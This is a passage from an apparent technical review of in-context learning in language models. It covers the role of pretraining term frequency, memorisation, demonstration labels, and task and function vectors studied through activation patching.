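Facts are easier to test than arithmetic because researchers can identify the documents from which a model might have learned a particular fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. Of 300 such documents they checked by hand, a third contained enough information to answer its question.

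BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, was given four examples in the prompt. It answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents in its training text, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Questions about rare facts were not harder in general, since people who could consult the relevant text did best on them. However, this shows only that the questions were clear, not that the answers were easy to remember.

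Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, and hardly at all on those that had few. Removing the documents took out about 30% of the training text, but the researchers compared accuracy only on the questions whose documents they had removed. The experiment is good evidence that exposure causes a model to know a fact, but weaker evidence about in-context learning, because the answers to trivia questions come from the weights, not from the examples.

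Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested a more precise change on newer models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, whose training text is public. They picked facts that a model had learned during a short stretch of early training, then retrained it from the start of that stretch on altered text. Replacing the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. Adding such documents earlier than usual helped the model learn the facts sooner. In both cases, other facts were barely affected.

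How often two terms occur together therefore explains only part of how a model learns a fact. The learning that remained could have come from earlier training text, which the researchers did not change, or from documents that connect the terms indirectly. Replacing every document that mentions either term eliminated the learning, but it changed 17 to 44% of the documents, which alters much more than the frequency of a few terms. The researchers asked all the questions without worked examples.

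*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) avoids some of these problems by continuing the training of finished models on sentences about people and institutions. The experiment kept the people and the number of sentences about each person the same, and changed only how often a person appeared with one institution rather than another. Seeing a pairing more often made models favour it in every run, but the effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. The direction of a frequency effect may therefore be predictable, but its size depends on more than the number of occurrences.

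### Frequency as an early shortcut

Frequency can also mislead a model. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Yik Siu Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training text of the OLMo 2 models, so a model that picks the more frequent name gets this question wrong. Across all countries, though, frequency and area are correlated (0.62 on logarithmic scales), so the more frequent name is a useful first guess.

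They trained small models with 163 million weights on natural text plus a few artificial sentences that state the correct comparison. At each stage of training, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict which name the language model would pick from the two names' frequencies, their order in the question and the true values. To see which of these mattered, they removed one at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. When the artificial sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models first picked the more frequent name, then favoured a particular position in the question, and finally began to pick the right answer. With 0.01% or less, the models never began to pick the right answer.

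The researchers tested the role of frequency by making every country about equally common in the training text. The early preference for frequent names almost disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. But balancing the countries meant choosing different passages, such as fewer articles about American politics and more about Madagascar, so other changes in the text may account for some of these effects.

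A Zipfian distribution delayed learning on the country-comparison task, whereas rare classes in Omniglot helped in-context learning because they were hard to memorise. The two results are compatible because a model needs to know facts about both countries to compare them, and a skewed distribution provides few chances to learn about rare ones.

The same order of phases appeared in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, which were trained on natural text alone. At the earliest public checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the model had to pick the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The 13B and 32B models later learned the correct comparison, but the 1B and 7B models never did. Chan, Huang and colleagues note that they didn't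 change the training data of the OLMo 2 models, so they have causal evidence only for the small models.

Frequency can have subtler effects in fully trained models. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) links differences in frequency to models' uneven treatment of logically equivalent facts. It uses word counts from the open Dolma corpus and tests models including OLMo 2 32B.

### Does it help if the training text uses the same words as the test?

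The studies so far count one word or pair of words at a time. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compare whole vocabularies. For a test with word frequencies $Q$ and a training corpus with word frequencies $P$, they calculate the cross-entropy

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w),$$

which is lower when the words of the test are common in the corpus. Suppose a word makes up 1% of the test. If it makes up one in 2,000 words of one corpus and one in 1,000 of another, it adds 0.11 bits to the first score and 0.10 to the second.

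Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on different corpora with the same procedure. In their main comparison of 3.36-billion-weight models, the corpus with the lower score produced the more accurate model on all eight benchmarks. Every corpus contained nearly all of the benchmarks' words, so the important difference was how common the words were.

They then changed the word frequencies by keeping only the 20% of documents in a corpus that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks. Each model trained on the same number of tokens. A model with 1.34 billion weights, trained on documents selected this way from the FineWeb-Edu corpus, averaged 61.9% accuracy on those seven benchmarks, compared with 59.1% after random selection. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks changed much less. In one setting, the researchers also retrained a model without the documents that overlapped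 with the test questions, and most of the gain remained.

This is better evidence than a correlation across finished models, but documents with the right words probably also have the right subjects and style, so word frequency may not have caused the improvement. Most of the tests also included no worked examples. Models trained on the selected text still scored highest with five examples in the prompt, but that could be because they knew the subject better, not because they used the examples better. On a benchmark of arithmetic problems, the overlap score failed to rank the corpora correctly. The original result about frequency was for arithmetic, so vocabulary overlap can't be a general version of it.

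An earlier study, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023), seems to conflict with this. It found that similarity to the training text did not predict which common benchmarks a model would do well on. But when the same task came in several languages, models did better in the languages more similar to their training text. The two studies are consistent if similarity matters only when the task stays the same. Kim and colleagues compared corpora on one benchmark at a time, whereas a comparison between benchmarks is also affected by how hard each one is.

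### Familiar words are not enough for few-shot learning

If frequent terms were the source of in-context learning, a model trained on text about a task's subject should be good at learning that task from examples. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, found otherwise. They trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, on different kinds of text, mostly with 1.3 billion weights. On a task of sorting news headlines by topic, the version trained on 73 billion tokens of news scored 48.0 without examples, ahead of the 42.8 of a version trained on all the sources together. With 70 examples in the prompt, the news version fell to 14.4 and the mixed version rose to 59.6. (The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.)

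The news model's training text contained many headlines and their vocabulary, which helped when the model was given no examples but not when it had to use them. A model trained on blogs scored 60.7 with examples. More training text also didn't make up for an unsuitable source. On film reviews, a model trained on 150 billion tokens of news and online community posts reached 54.2% accuracy with examples, not much better than always giving the more common answer. A model trained on a mixture of all the sources reached 74.7% with only 6 billion tokens of distinct text.

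Training on two sources sometimes produced an ability that training on either alone did not. In a reading test based on Korean Wikipedia, a model trained on encyclopedias gave the exact answer to 0.7% of the questions, and one trained on a question-and-answer website did so for 4.9%. A model trained on both reached 42.1%. The encyclopedia corpus was very small, which may explain why the model trained on it failed, but the result still shows that training on the right subject matter isn't enough. Shin and colleagues didn't determine what blogs or combined sources provide that news lacks. It could be greater variety, a different pattern of repetition or more passages laid out like a prompt.

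Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, searched for training passages that improve few-shot accuracy. They looked for passages that would push the weights of Meta's OPT-6.7B in the same direction as training on few-shot prompts would, then trained the model a little more on fewer than 2,000 of them. With examples in the prompt, its accuracy at detecting spam messages reached 64.7%, compared with 46.6% after the same amount of training on random passages. Without examples, accuracy stayed at about 44%. For four of six tasks, passages chosen for a task clearly improved few-shot accuracy on it. The researchers reported the best of up to five rounds of selection, which may somewhat overstate the gains.

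The helpful passages contained more rare words than random ones, but were no closer in subject to the tasks. The earlier part of a long passage was also less useful than usual for predicting what came next. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages train a model to pick out the relevant parts of a long context. The finding about rare words fits the Omniglot experiments, where many rare classes favoured in-context learning. However, it concerns small improvements to an already trained model, and these features were only correlated with the improvement.

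In both studies, familiarity with a task's subject did not always come with the ability to learn from examples. The frequency of a task's terms can explain why a model that already learns in context solves one problem and fails at another. This explanation is most convincing when the answer is a fact the model has to recall. It doesn't explain why the model trained on blogs could use examples while the one trained on news could not, even for news headlines.

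## Does in-context learning work on material the model cannot have memorised?

Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J did better on arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training text. An extreme interpretation of such frequency results is that in-context learning is a kind of recall, where the examples in a prompt only help a model retrieve text it has already seen. If so, a model should fail on patterns that its training text doesn't contain.

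Niu and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and on several Llama models. They designed six tasks and ran 1,000 prompts per task on each model. An answer counted as correct only if the right token was the model's most probable next token.

### Patterns in random words

Four of the tasks use random words. In the copying task, the prompt contains a random sequence of, say, ten words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, and then the first ten words again. The model should continue with the target. A list of only 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different ten-word sequences, while the Pile, Pythia's training text, has about $2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, so the sequence is almost certainly new to the model. In a harder version, random words interrupt the sequence just before its last word, and these words are different when the sequence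 is repeated.

In the position task, the model has to work out from examples which word to pick. A prompt might read "chair seven north → seven, paper oil glad → oil, river shoe ten →". The answer is "shoe", because the rule is to give the second word. In the content task, each example is a string of random words followed by a label that depends on which of two key words the string contains. Niu and colleagues regard this as a basic form of sentiment classification, where the label depends on whether a text contains positive or negative features.

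The Pythia models' accuracy, in per cent, included these results:

| Task | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after ten words | 4.8 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Copying, five words inserted | 0.6 | 17.9 | 64.9 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Position, last of four words | 0.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 78.9 | 90.1 |
| Position, second of four words | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Content, no other words | 25.5 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
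| Content, ten other words | 18.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Models with at least 410 million parameters copied random sequences almost perfectly and learned which arbitrary label went with which arbitrary word. They could not have memorised the answers, because the training text did not link these words to these answers. The models must have learned general procedures for copying and comparing, which they could apply to new content.

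The procedures work only on some patterns. When the answer was the second of four words, Pythia-12B did no better than chance (25%), while Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, reached 40%. With ten other words in the content task, Pythia-12B scored 66.9% (chance is 50%), barely more than a model one-thirtieth its size.

Niu and colleagues define in-context learning as any prediction that depends on a pattern in the context, which is broader than few-shot accuracy. Copying alone would be weak evidence about few-shot learning, since induction heads can copy without working out a task. The position and content tasks are better evidence because the model has to infer a rule from several examples.

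### Does it matter what the model copies?

Olsson and colleagues described the copying ability as working on any tokens. A model that strictly followed such a rule would copy rare tokens as well as common ones.

To test this, Niu and colleagues used each token's number in the vocabulary as a rough guide to its frequency. Common tokens tend to get low numbers because the software that builds the vocabulary repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pieces of text. They split the vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 tokens and ran the copying task on each. Accuracy fell as the token numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.70 for the 1.4-billion-weight model and −0.76 for the largest.

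These correlations show how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Frequency is also not the only factor. Accuracy was lower in every frequency range, even the most common, than in the main experiment, which used whole English words. The ranges can include word fragments, which may be harder to copy for reasons other than frequency.

A model might also apply the same copying rule to every token but represent the rare ones poorly. Training updates a rare token's embedding less often, so an attention head may not reliably distinguish it from other tokens. The result therefore refutes the claim that copying works equally well for all tokens, but it doesn't rule out a general copying mechanism that sometimes receives poor embeddings.

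The effect of sequence length is further evidence against a strict rule. In every copying prompt, the last word is normally enough to find the target, because it has appeared once before, immediately followed by the target. Yet with ten unrelated words in between, Pythia-12B scored 82.2% when the repeated sequence was one word long, 97.6% when it was two and 99.9% when it was ten.

This is reasonable behaviour for a model trained on natural text. When a token recurred in the web pages that Aoyama and colleagues measured, the same token followed it only 7 to 14% of the time, so one repeated word is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too. A longer match is stronger evidence. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had further training to follow instructions, needed a longer match than the original model to copy reliably. With a single repeated word and a gap of 20 words,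 it copied the target 30.9% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the original model. With a ten-word sequence, both copied almost perfectly.

The difference between common and rare tokens was largest when copying first appeared. Pythia-12B showed almost no copying during the first 512 of its 143,000 training steps. By step 1,000 it had begun to copy, mostly common tokens. The gap then narrowed but never closed, as the strength of the correlation with vocabulary number fell across the models from about 0.95 at step 1,000 to about 0.7 at step 20,000, and stayed there. The gap was similar in all models with at least 410 million weights. Niu and colleagues conclude that more training or larger models won't remove it, but they can't be sure because their largest model had only 12 billion weights.

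Their last two tasks require both the prompt and stored knowledge. In one, the model sees translations such as "cat → Katze" and has to translate another word. In the other, it reads a hypothetical in which Canada and Germany switch capitals and Canada's becomes Berlin, and it has to answer that Germany's is now Ottawa. Translation improved gradually throughout training and with model size, while performance on the capitals fluctuated. These tasks separate in-context learning from memory less cleanly than the random words do, because a model may improve just by learning more words or capitals.

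### Two ways to measure memorisation

A model that can do a task without recall may still rely on recall when the answer is in its training text. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, looked for signs of this in GPT-4, using four public datasets that were probably part of its training text. They gave GPT-4 the first 60 to 80% of an item, asked for the rest, and counted the item as memorised if the continuation matched the original exactly or nearly. They repeated this with up to 200 other items from the dataset as examples, and also measured GPT-4's accuracy on the dataset's actual task with the same numbers of examples.

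When prompts didn't name the dataset, GPT-4 reproduced 11 to 16.5% of the items without examples and 24 to 75% with 200 examples. It did about as well when the examples had no labels. On three datasets, task accuracy also rose with the number of examples, and it correlated with the share of items memorised at between 0.88 and 1.00. On the fourth dataset, which had the lowest share memorised, examples reduced accuracy.

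The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each seems to rest on only five points, one for each number of examples, and any two quantities that rise with the number of examples will correlate. The completion test may also measure in-context learning. In WNLI, the dataset with the highest memorised share, the second sentence of an item restates part of the first with the pronoun replaced. A model that has seen a few such pairs could follow "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" with "Pete is very successful" without having memorised the item.

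Other items are much harder to guess. GPT-4 completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?", exactly as in the dataset, so it probably did recall some items. Niu and colleagues agree that recall and pattern-following can occur together, and that much of what earlier studies called in-context learning may have been memorisation.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured a looser kind of memorisation, which doesn't require a model to reproduce any text word for word. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers, then estimated from the Pile how likely an answer phrase $b$ is, given a question phrase $a$:

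$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}.$$

Here $C(a,b)$ is the number of documents that contain both phrases and $C(a)$ is the number of times $a$ occurs. If "Dante" occurred 1,000 times and 200 documents mentioned both Dante and Florence, the estimate would be 0.2. Wang and colleagues checked whether the Pythia models gave higher probabilities to answer phrases with higher estimates. They treat a strong rank correlation between the two as a sign of memorisation.

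The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and fell as models got larger. It was not significant for translation or school mathematics. Larger models also produced more translations containing phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

Even so, the models translated better from or into languages whose phrase pairs were more common in the training text. Frequent exposure can therefore correlate with better performance even when a model's probabilities don't follow the counts. For example, seeing more French may help a model learn the language well enough to translate new sentences. But this comparison covers only six languages, and French is also closer to English than Hungarian is, which could make it easier to translate.

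Wang and colleagues treat a weaker correlation as evidence of more generalisation. This is questionable because a model that makes arbitrary mistakes would also have a weak correlation, and the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems. The prompts also contained no worked examples, so the study shows which tasks rely on recall but not how much recall contributes to the benefit of examples.

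### What do the labels in a prompt contribute?

If examples mostly help a model find a task it already knows, incorrect labels should do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with up to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. Prompts with random labels still usually worked better than prompts without examples.

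Other parts of the examples mattered more. Using unrelated sentences as the inputs lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as the labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from an input. Examples that contained only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, what the possible answers are and how to lay them out. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is task recognition.

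The average loss is small, but some individual losses are large. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a weak test, because with two classes half of them are correct by chance.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%, and one that ignores them should score as usual. With flipped labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all of its answers, so it followed the examples most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the largest original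 GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

In another experiment, Wei, Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters performed at chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did clearly better.

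The difference Pan and colleagues found between task recognition and task learning helps reconcile these findings with those of Min and colleagues. In small models, random labels with familiar meanings worked better than arbitrary symbols paired consistently with the inputs. In the largest models, with 32 examples, the consistent symbols worked better. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer and were given only 16 examples. Their result applies to models that rely mainly on recognition, not to in-context learning in general.

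Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning from examples with unrelated labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but worse at learning from examples with flipped labels. When every example label was flipped, the original PaLM models' accuracy against the usual labels fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning had strengthened the usual meanings of the labels more than the models' ability to override them.

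*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that Llama and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even at the largest context sizes. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that even hundreds of examples often fail to overcome a label's usual meaning in smaller models.

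There may be no sharp size threshold, though. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, built partly or wholly without attention, improved on several tasks when the prompt included flipped examples. They may still have often given the usual labels, because the study scored answers against the flipped labels. A model that starts out with the usual meanings scores low at first, so it can improve by switching only some of its answers.

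### Which part should frequency affect most?

To answer a few-shot prompt, a model has to recognise the task or work out a new one, then produce the answer. Term frequency should matter most when the answer is a stored fact, such as the colour of corn in the fruit prompt. The strong correlation for trivia questions fits this, and so does the near-perfect copying of random words, because the prompt contains the answer.

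Frequency probably also helps with recognising the task, because familiar labels and layouts are better clues. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, numbers and letters worked better as arbitrary labels than symbols such as "@". They suggest, but didn't test, that this is because numbers and letters are more common in the training text. GPT-J's results on the arithmetic prompts with "#" also suggest that frequency affects more than recall.

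Working out an arbitrary mapping should depend least on term frequency, provided the model represents the tokens well. Frequency could even hurt when the mapping contradicts what the model knows. The more often "wonderful" has appeared near "positive" in the training text, the harder it should be for the model to learn from a few examples that a wonderful film should be labelled "negative".

Researchers could test whether term frequency affects recall but not the learning of new mappings by sorting reviews by how often their words occur near the usual label in the training text. If so, as these pairings become more common, accuracy should rise with ordinary labels, stay about the same with arbitrary ones, and fall with flipped ones when the flipped label counts as correct. If accuracy also rose steeply with arbitrary labels, frequency would have to affect the learning of new mappings too.

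## What are task vectors, and how much of in-context learning do they account for?

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a transformer answers a few-shot prompt in two separate stages, with a single vector passing between them:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S)).$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query. On the left, the model processes the examples and the query together. On the right, $\mathcal{A}$ turns the examples into a task vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$ without using the query, and $f$ computes the answer from the query and $\theta$ alone. In the fruit prompt, $\theta$ would represent something like "give the colour" and would be the same whether the query was corn or plum.

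It isn't obvious that a transformer works this way, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query. A model could instead compare the query directly with each example, as the models in the Omniglot experiments did.

Most of the evidence on task vectors shows that inserting one is enough to make a model perform a task. It doesn't show that the model relies on such a vector when it processes an ordinary prompt, or explain why the model can learn in context.

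### Extracting a vector and inserting it

Hendel and colleagues used a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and overwrite the residual stream at its arrow after layer $L$ with the saved vector. The remaining layers then produce an answer.

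The dummy query ensures that the vector doesn't already contain the answer for corn. The second run leaves out the examples, so the later layers can't attend to them.

The researchers tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word, forming a past tense or naming a country's capital. They used seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, and chose $L$ by trying different layers on separate data. The best layer was always near the middle. On average, the inserted vector kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while the models reached only 10–20% without examples or a vector.

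Results varied by task. LLaMA 13B put verbs into the past tense with 98% accuracy from examples and 100% from the vector, compared with 1% from the query alone. But when Pythia-2.8B translated English words into Spanish, accuracy was 26% from the vector, compared with 76% from examples.

The vectors depended mainly on the task. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. They also converted the vectors into token scores, as the model does after its last layer. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for translation from French included "English", a word that wasn't in the prompt. But a vector can be effective even when its top tokens don't describe the task. Pythia-12B's vector for the same task gave only common words and fragments such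 as "in" and "and", yet it worked fairly well (68%, compared with 80% from examples).

### Building a vector from a few attention heads

Much of the residual stream's content at the arrow may be unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that supply the task information.

They first averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for a task. Then they gave the model a prompt with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

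$$\text{score} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

If the replacement raised the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, the score would be 0.06. The researchers averaged the scores over all tasks and selected the best heads: 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

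$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{selected heads}} \bar{a}^{\,t}.$$

Yin and Steinhardt call the heads that carry these vectors FV heads, or function vector heads, and compare them with induction heads.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the model. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
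|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The test included only queries that GPT-J gets right with ten intact examples, so the 57.5% means that the vector recovered a little over half of the model's few-shot successes. Accuracy was higher with shuffled examples, probably because they still show the model the layout and the kind of answer to give, so the vector has less to supply.

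Hendel and colleagues copy the whole activation at one position and overwrite what was there, whereas Todd and colleagues add the output of a few attention heads to the existing activation. Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J, and accuracy without examples reached only 9.5%. This is not a fair test of Hendel and colleagues' method, because they replaced the activation instead of adding to it and chose the layer that worked best.

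Function vectors also work in text unlike the original prompts. When GPT-J continued sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The vectors also contain more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues constructed a new vector that matched the antonym vector's scores for the 100 most probable tokens, but it produced only 4.8% accuracy without examples, compared with 48.2% for the original.

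Vectors for some tasks can be made by adding and subtracting the vectors for other tasks. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. GPT-J was right 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% with ten examples and 15% with a function vector extracted for the task. The method worked poorly for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6% with the assembled vector and 45% with examples. The result on capitals shows that the vector extracted from a prompt isn't always the best one the model could use.

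### Training a vector instead of extracting it

If an extracted vector fails, a single vector may be insufficient for the task, or the method may have extracted a poor one. Yang, Cho and colleagues separated these possibilities by training vectors directly in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025). They added a vector to the residual stream and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce the model's loss on queries without examples.

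They compared the methods with Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks, including simple word tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At the last position in a middle layer, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy, the extracted task vectors 37.8% and the function vectors 37.3%. Ordinary prompts with eight examples gave just under 80%. The 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues recovered doesn't hold for this wider set of tasks, at least when the layer is fixed in the middle.

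One vector was enough for these tasks, so the extracted vectors scored low because of how they were extracted or what the model had formed while reading the examples. Their sensitivity to position has the same possible causes, since trained vectors still reached 78.4% when inserted at the fourth token instead of the last, while both kinds of extracted vector fell below 3%.

A trained vector shows what the later layers can respond to, but not what the model computes from a prompt. Training the vector is a small form of fine-tuning, because gradient descent adjusts thousands of numbers to fit correct answers. Yang and colleagues compare it with established fine-tuning methods.

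A trained vector may also represent less than a whole task. The vector trained on one dataset of sentence pairs, SNLI, scored 46.2% on another, RTE, and at most 1.3% on the other five tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to the two datasets' shared labels, "true" and "false". But 46.2% is no better than guessing between two labels, so the vector seems to have led the model to answer with one of them without helping it pick the correct one.

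Yang and colleagues then traced how the vectors affect the answer. Vectors trained for early layers give unrelated words when converted into token scores. Later layers, mainly through their attention heads, gradually turn these vectors towards the possible answer words. This process is close to linear, so a single matrix can reproduce most of it. Vectors trained for late layers already point towards the answer words, so they may do little more than promote those words.

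### Why one vector may not be enough

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt. They call this the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture in the conference version of the paper. If the conjecture is correct, a model can learn some tasks from several examples but not from one task vector.

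Their argument starts with a simplified transformer whose tasks have the form $y = Wx$, where the matrix $W$ defines the task. From $n$ examples, one attention layer can form the estimate

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top$$

(up to a constant) and answer a query with $W'x$. A task vector contains only a weighted sum of the inputs, $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and the same weighted sum of the outputs, $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. The estimate then becomes

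$$W' = \bar y\, \bar x^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, so $W'x$ is a multiple of $\bar y$ whatever the query.

Take a task that switches the case of a letter. Let $(1,0)$ stand for "a" and $(0,1)$ for "A", with the two examples "a → A" and "A → a". If the model keeps the examples separate, it gets

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

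which correctly turns each letter into the other. If it blends them with equal weights, both $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are $(1,1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now both "a" and "A" produce $(1,1)$, an even mixture of the two answers that doesn't preserve which output belonged to which input. Unequal weights change the mixture, but both queries still get the same answer, so at most one can be right. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

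They tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing tasks with their opposites, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with ten examples in the prompt and then with the task vector:

| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| Present tense, "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
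| Singular, plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| English, French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |

The letter task is the clearest illustration. The model always switched the case correctly when given examples, but with the vector it could produce the right letter and got the case right only about half the time. Mixed translation is less informative because the model did poorly even with examples. Vectors did well on copying (98%) and on antonyms (73%, compared with 83% from examples). Dong and colleagues link these results to the two exceptions in their proof, $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

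The theory can't be literally true of Llama, though. A rank-one rule's outputs all lie along one line, so it couldn't answer "B" for "b" and "C" for "c". It would therefore fail at ordinary capitalisation too, and at copying many different letters, but Llama scored 91% on capitalisation with a vector. Llama's weights already contain the link between "b" and "B", so the vector only has to get the model to use it. The limit may therefore apply to what the model has to take from the prompt, such as which case goes with which, and not to the whole mapping.

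Even this narrower limit may not apply to every vector. A vector that represented "switch the case" would be enough if the later layers could carry out that instruction. Training a vector on the mixed letters would test this, but Yang and colleagues did not do so. If it worked, the limit would be in the vectors that models form from examples, not in what a single vector can make a model do.

Other results also only partly fit the idea that a task vector acts like a blended example. In small linear transformers, a task vector performed about as well as one example. In Llama-13B, a vector made from ten examples scored 85.2% on grammar tasks, compared with 56.2% for one actual example, so the vector was much more informative than a typical example. Dong and colleagues also inserted vectors at every arrow in a prompt instead of only the last. On the mixed tasks with four visible examples, this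 raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.5%, a smaller gain than we would expect if the lack of separate examples were the main problem.

### Where transferable vectors appear

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined vectors from different points in a prompt, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Each example in the prompt was a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". Vectors from the colon just before an answer worked well when inserted into a prompt without examples, and for 12 of 14 simple tasks they worked better when taken from prompts with more examples. Vectors from the other formatting tokens almost never worked.

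A simple classifier could still identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at those other tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep track of the task throughout the prompt but don't form a representation that can drive the answer until one is needed.

This contrast partly results from the method. In the main test, the researchers inserted each activation at the same kind of token it came from. An activation from the letter "Q" may fail because the model doesn't read the task from that position, even if the activation contains useful information. Moving activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored the task, so the difference between the tokens is large but not absolute.

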